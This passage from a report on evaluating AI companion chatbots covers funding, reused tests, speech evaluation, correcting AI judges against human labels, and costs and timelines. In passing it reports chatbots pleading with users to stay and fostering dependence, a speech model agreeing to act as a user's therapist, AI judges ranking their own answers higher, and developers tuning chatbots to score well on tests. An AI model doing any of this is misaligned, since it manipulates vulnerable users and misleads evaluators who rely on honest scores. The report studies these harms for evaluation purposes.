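The study also shows that no amount of funding would let outsiders fully report a developer's labour conditions if the developer kept its contracts secret. Public control doesn't guarantee openness either. Release reports from government-run developers scored only 0.36 on average, compared with 0.56 for industry and 0.77 for academia, although the government and academic groups were small, with 11 and eight models respectively.

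Reuel and colleagues suggest spending some of the money on shared infrastructure, such as software that reports energy use automatically. This would lower C for every developer and help small ones most. As with procurement, this is a proposal and there are no results yet.

Academics are usually rewarded with publications, and evaluation research can be published. Reuel and colleagues' study, for example, appeared at a leading machine learning conference. But the benchmark developers Li and colleagues interviewed said they hadn't kept their benchmarks updated because the incentives were weak and the work takes time and money. One who works on mental health added that he would need new data, which is hard to get in his field.

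Universities and journals could give credit for updating a test, repeating someone else's trial or publishing a null result. A funder could hold back part of a grant until the team has released a second version of its test. A conference could accept short reports on rerunning last year's dependence test with this year's chatbots. These steps would cost little, but five interviews are weak evidence of how much difference they would make. They also wouldn't make companies publish their own results.

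### Box-ticking and small developers

Stronger incentives to publish can produce more paperwork without better evaluation. Reuel and colleagues worry that drawing attention to gaps in reporting could encourage superficial compliance. Suppose a regulator rewarded companies for scoring 3, the top score on Reuel and colleagues' scale. The maker of a companion chatbot could earn that score by describing in great detail a questionnaire about whether users find the chatbot friendly, without reporting anything about whether users become dependent on it. Even sincere evaluations can mislead if they define harm too narrowly. For example, a bias test with only two genders can't detect bias against non-binary people.

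One safeguard is to reward the quality of the evidence as well as the amount of detail. A buyer or regulator could ask for a measure that independent researchers have validated, and have someone rerun the analysis for a random sample of reports. Asking for less also helps, because one well-chosen trial of dependence is more useful than short statements on 30 risks.

Fixed costs are harder on small companies. A $500,000 test costs 1% of annual revenue for a company with $50 million in sales, but 50% for one with $1 million. Reuel and colleagues warn that reporting requirements could fall hardest on small developers and on organisations in the Global South. If only large companies can afford to comply, the rules may also protect them from competition.

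The number of people who use a product, their hours of use, and whether they include children would be a fairer basis for requiring a trial than company size. Exempting every small company would be a mistake because a team of four can run a companion app with millions of users. Companies below the threshold might report only complaints and hours of use, while those above it would have to take part in a proper trial. A public fund could pay some of the trial's cost for companies with low revenue.

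## Which steps are feasible soon

A public fund for trials could take years to set up, but evaluators can improve some tests within weeks. A step is feasible soon if:

- the method already exists
- someone is able and willing to pay for it
- it doesn't need a new law
- a developer can't block it by refusing to cooperate.

Counting how often a companion chatbot pleads with users to stay meets all four criteria, because a university team needs only ordinary accounts and a few raters. A study of the company's usage logs does not meet them all, because the company can refuse to share the logs. Mandatory audits first need a law, and a formal standard for measuring dependence first needs a method that experts agree on.

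Weidinger et al. and Rauh et al. propose three shortcuts for testing model outputs. Evaluators can reuse existing tests, convert speech and images to text so that text-based tests work on them, or have AI models write and score the tests. Both groups present these as first steps and warn that each shortcut can mislead.

### Reusing existing tests

Developers often reuse tests, especially when they are in a hurry. To evaluate GPT-3, OpenAI adapted a 2019 test of bias in the tone of generated text. DeepMind ran the same analysis on Gopher with more prompts, and Google later used those prompts to test PaLM 2 for toxicity in several languages.

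Reusing existing tests saves work and makes results easier to compare, but a test can fail in a new setting. Hate speech classifiers, for example, are usually trained on conversations between people, often from social media. Such a classifier would probably not flag a companion chatbot for saying "your friends don't understand you the way I do".

A good score on a reused test may also not carry over to other tasks. In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) trained speech models to answer one multiple-choice gender-bias test in a particular way, then tried them on others. After training on Spoken StereoSet, Qwen2-Audio chose the answer that went against the stereotype on 284 of 285 new questions from the same test. After training on a test about occupations instead, it did so on 142 of the same questions, barely more than the 132 without either round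 of training.

The researchers also asked for longer answers, such as career advice and a bedtime story about the speaker. Training shifted some of these answers as intended, but inconsistently, and sometimes had side effects, such as changing how much emotional comfort the model offered. Training a model on the test is an extreme case, so an ordinary model's score still has some value. But a developer that tunes its chatbot to a reused test could get a near-perfect score without changing much else.

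Rauh and colleagues recommend adapting old tests rather than copying them, and finding out what a test was originally for and how the new setting differs. A team that wants to test a spoken companion could start with the 14 overreliance behaviours that Nguyen and colleagues looked for in text chats, then check whether the same behaviours appear in a few dozen spoken conversations.

### Turning speech and images into text

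A transcript loses the speaker's tone. Weidinger and colleagues point out that it can miss sarcasm, and that a fake recording of a real person's voice can do harm that the words don't show.

Using captioning software to evaluate generated images can introduce errors. Rauh and colleagues mention software that tends to label people on motorcycles as men. Suppose an image generator draws 50 men and 50 women on motorcycles, and the software labels 20 of the women as men. An evaluator who reads only the captions will count 70 men and wrongly conclude that the generator is biased toward men.

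Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, tested what a transcript misses in conversations similar to those with a companion chatbot. They wrote 38 scripts in which a simulated user gradually reveals a mental health problem to OpenAI's speech model gpt-realtime. In the seventh turn, the user asks the model to promise something a chatbot shouldn't, such as to check in every day or be the user's therapist. The model agreed in 58% of the spoken conversations and 63% of the text-only ones, which isn't a significant difference.

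The model's voice also changed at that point. Its replies were about 4.5 seconds shorter than in the first three turns, and it spoke faster, more quietly and at a lower pitch. None of this would appear in a transcript, but an AI judge found the 58% by reading transcripts, so they were enough to catch the main failure. It isn't clear how the change in voice would affect a user. When two people rated the warmth of 30 clips, their scores hardly agreed.

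AI judges can't yet reliably use tone of voice, even when they're given the recording. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) made pairs of conversations with the same words, in which the user starts to sound frustrated at different points. Human and AI judges heard one version and chose which of two replies suited it. People got a median of 90% right, while the best AI judge got 54.5%. Guessing would give 50%.

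People also found the task hard on single remarks, with a median accuracy of 63%, and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well at 65%. When Gemini heard both versions side by side and had to match each to a reply, it was right 91% of the time. It could apparently detect the difference but often failed to use it. Newer models may do better, and evaluators can run the same check on any judge they plan to use.

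Other studies had similar results. *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges trailed human listeners by an average of 32 percentage points on features such as speed and emphasis. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) gave judges spoken dialogues as audio, transcripts, or both, and found that adding the audio helped some judges and interfered with others.

A cheaper improvement is to add notes such as "laughs" or "sighs" to the transcript. According to *MTalk-Bench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4's scores for tone correlated at 0.89 with human judgements when it read annotated transcripts. For judges that heard raw audio, the correlation was as low as 0.04. Someone still has to write the notes, and any mistakes in them will affect the score. For a spoken companion, it seems reasonable to have an AI judge score the annotated transcripts and people listen to a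 sample of the recordings.

### Letting models write and score tests

AI models can write hundreds of test messages in minutes. Using them as judges also spares human raters from reading disturbing material. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 draft their scripts from World Health Organization guidance, then checked each script themselves.

Weidinger and colleagues thought in 2023 that this approach worked mainly for unsafe outputs, and less well for what a system fails to do. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* partly addresses this by listing desirable behaviours and checking whether they occur. For example, a judge can detect that a companion never suggests calling a friend, but only if its instructions include checking for this.

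A bigger worry is that a judge may miss faults it shares with other models from its family. The evidence on favouritism is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked each other's answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. By contrast, *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for judges to score models from their own family leniently. Its comparisons between models were stable with most choices of judge, but not when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge.

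The difference may come from the task. The medical judges ranked eight responses, several of them similar in quality, so a slight preference could move a response up a place or two. The child safety judges decided whether each response was a failure, which leaves less room for personal preference. If so, evaluators should ask judges whether a response breaks a specific rule rather than which of several responses is best.

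Using several AI judges helps only with biases they don't share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of how wordy a model was correlated much more strongly with the length of its responses (0.87) than people's ratings did (0.44). A panel of such judges could agree and still be wrong, so evaluators need some human labels.

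### Correcting an AI judge

Suppose an AI judge labels conversations with a companion chatbot as pleading or harmless, and human raters label a sample of the same conversations. The sample provides two figures. Sensitivity is the share of pleading conversations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it correctly leaves alone. The judge's flags are a mixture of hits and false alarms:

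flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here are the results for two invented chatbots and a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
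|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 12% | 8% |
| Calculation | (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) | (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) |
| Corrected rate | 9.3% | 4.0% |

Chatbot B pleads in 40 of every 1,000 conversations. The judge correctly flags 32 of these, but it also flags 48 of the 960 harmless ones, so most of its flags are wrong. Chatbot A pleads 1.5 times as often as chatbot B according to the judge's raw counts, and 2.3 times as often after correcting for the judge's errors.

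If the judge flagged less than 5% of conversations, the formula would give a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero in such cases. That study used 164 hand-labelled pairs of review comments to correct a judge's decisions on 65,704 pairs. A corrected rate of zero means only that the judge can't distinguish the harm from its false alarms, so the harm may still occur.

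The corrected rate also needs a margin of error that reflects the size of the human-labelled sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate one. In its example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity flags 30% of responses, and about 200 labelled responses are enough for a 95% confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

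That is too imprecise for a rare harm. If people labelled 200 random conversations with chatbot B, the corrected rate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, no matter how many more conversations the judge scored. The human labels alone would give a margin of about 3 points. For a single measurement, the team would do better to ignore the judge and report what the raters found.

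The correction is more useful when a team can reuse the same labels, for instance to evaluate next month's version of the chatbot. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid when the mix of good and bad responses changes, but it still depends on the judge's error rates staying the same.

The correction also assumes that the human labels are right. In Ivry and Watanabe's study, people recognised 97% of the unsafe dialogues but marked about 15% of the safe ones as unsafe. If raters make that many mistakes about pleading, the correction will reproduce them.

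### When the judge errs differently on each model

Suppose chatbot A has an affectionate style that the judge often mistakes for pleading, so the judge's specificity is 90% for A but 95% for B. Chatbot A's corrected rate is then (0.12 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 2.9%, which is lower than B's 4.0%. A team that used the same correction for both would wrongly conclude that A is worse.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this, using biology questions with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

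| Method | Estimate of Gemma's lead (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse and still produced an interval that excluded zero, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt it. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing by a number that small magnifies any mistake. Separate corrections avoided this misleading result, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

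PPI++ starts with the rate that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it according to how the judge's scores on the full set differ from its scores on the sample. If the judge is poor, its scores get little weight. PPI++ was the only method that put Gemma ahead, though it overestimated the lead.

Fiedler shows that the problem in biology was predictable from the judge's error rates. In mathematics the error rates looked better, but the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen when the two models were almost equal. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, and making weaker claims if they are low or differ a lot. For two companion chatbots, this means labelling a sample from each, which doubles the work.

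### What the steps cost and how long they take

Human labels are affordable for most teams. If three raters each spend ten minutes on each of 200 conversations, the work takes 100 hours and costs $6,000 at an illustrative $60 an hour. Paying $100 to each participant in a trial with two groups of 650 people, enough to detect a small effect with 95% power, would cost $130,000. Staff, recruitment and a clinician on call would add to that.

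Weidinger and colleagues describe a trade-off between cost and realism. Automated tests are cheap and easy to repeat but can't capture complex harms, while long studies of people in their own surroundings are accurate but expensive. The effort a benchmark takes also depends heavily on its purpose. A team of five could produce Kim and colleagues' 38 scripts, but MLCommons needed 24,000 prompts per language for AILuminate.

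A twelve-week trial of an AI companion would probably take about a year, including ethics approval, recruitment and analysis.

Formal standards take longer to develop. The first European standard for AI took more than three years. At that pace, the ISO/IEC project on chatbot quality, begun in September 2025, would finish in late 2028.

Research norms change even more slowly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines as its model. A committee proposed them in 2015, thousands of journals and organisations adopted them, and a substantially revised version came out in 2025. In the paper's account, a practice first becomes possible, then easy, expected, rewarding and finally required. The team expects its own 33 guidelines for trials to follow a similar path. A whole field takes a decade to change,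 but a single journal or funder could require registered plans next year.

The table lists the main proposals roughly in order of how long they would take. The times for formal standards and research norms are based on these precedents, and the others are estimates.

| Step | Time needed | Who must act | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the version, settings and rater instructions with each result | Days | Anyone who runs a test | Habit; companies that don't reveal the version |
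| Adapt an existing test and try it on a small sample | Weeks | Universities and nonprofits | The test may not be valid in the new setting |
| Check an AI judge against human labels for each chatbot | Weeks | Anyone who uses an AI judge | Cost of raters; disagreement between them |
| Test spoken replies with annotated transcripts and human listeners | A few months | Evaluators and speech researchers | Listeners disagree about tone |
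| Link usage logs to surveys of consenting users | Months, once a company agrees | Developers | Refusal; privacy |
| Ask for evidence in public contracts | The next round of purchasing | Health services and other public buyers | No effect on apps sold only to consumers |
| Run a randomised trial of a public app | About a year | Universities and funders | Money; updates during the trial |
| Build a hidden benchmark for dependence | One to two years | A body such as MLCommons, with clinicians and users | No agreed definition; cost of upkeep |
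| Write a formal standard | Three years or more | Standards committees | No agreed method |
| Require audits or disclosure by law | Unpredictable | Legislators | Political opposition; too few qualified auditors |
| Make good trial practice the norm | Up to a decade | Journals, funders and universities | Weak incentives; extra work |

The first four steps meet all the feasibility criteria, although a company could still suspend evaluators' accounts. A trial also meets them if someone pays for it.

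### What should come first

Weidinger and colleagues recommend taking the quick steps now while building a fuller programme, partly because the cost of fixing a hazard tends to rise exponentially over a system's life. A rough test of an AI companion's goodbye messages could lead its maker to change them before launch, while the results of a trial would probably come after people had got used to the product.

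The 33 guidelines for trials are meant to be adopted in full, and Rauh and colleagues warn that a badly reused test can create "a false sense of security". But the guidelines' team still expects institutions to make some practices, such as registering a plan in advance, compulsory before others.

Which side is right depends on how the result will be used. If a quick test finds a chatbot pleading with users, its maker has something to fix, even if nobody knows exactly how often this happens. But a quick test that finds nothing is poor evidence of safety, and a regulator shouldn't approve a product because of it.

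Researchers also disagree about whether to spend limited money on rating chatbots' outputs or running trials with people. At the illustrative prices above, $130,000 would pay either the participants in one trial or the raters for about 21 chatbots. The ImpactBench team wants to anticipate effects on users before they occur, which favours testing the outputs of many chatbots. Mondal and Bhardwaj would choose the trial, because a count of outputs may be only weakly related to what happens to users.

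The trial seems the better use of the money for studying dependence, provided it tests a feature many companion chatbots share, such as daily reminders. Its result would then apply to more than one product and help evaluators decide which outputs are worth counting. The cheaper test is enough for checking whether a chatbot begs users not to log off, since few people would need a trial to be persuaded that it shouldn't.
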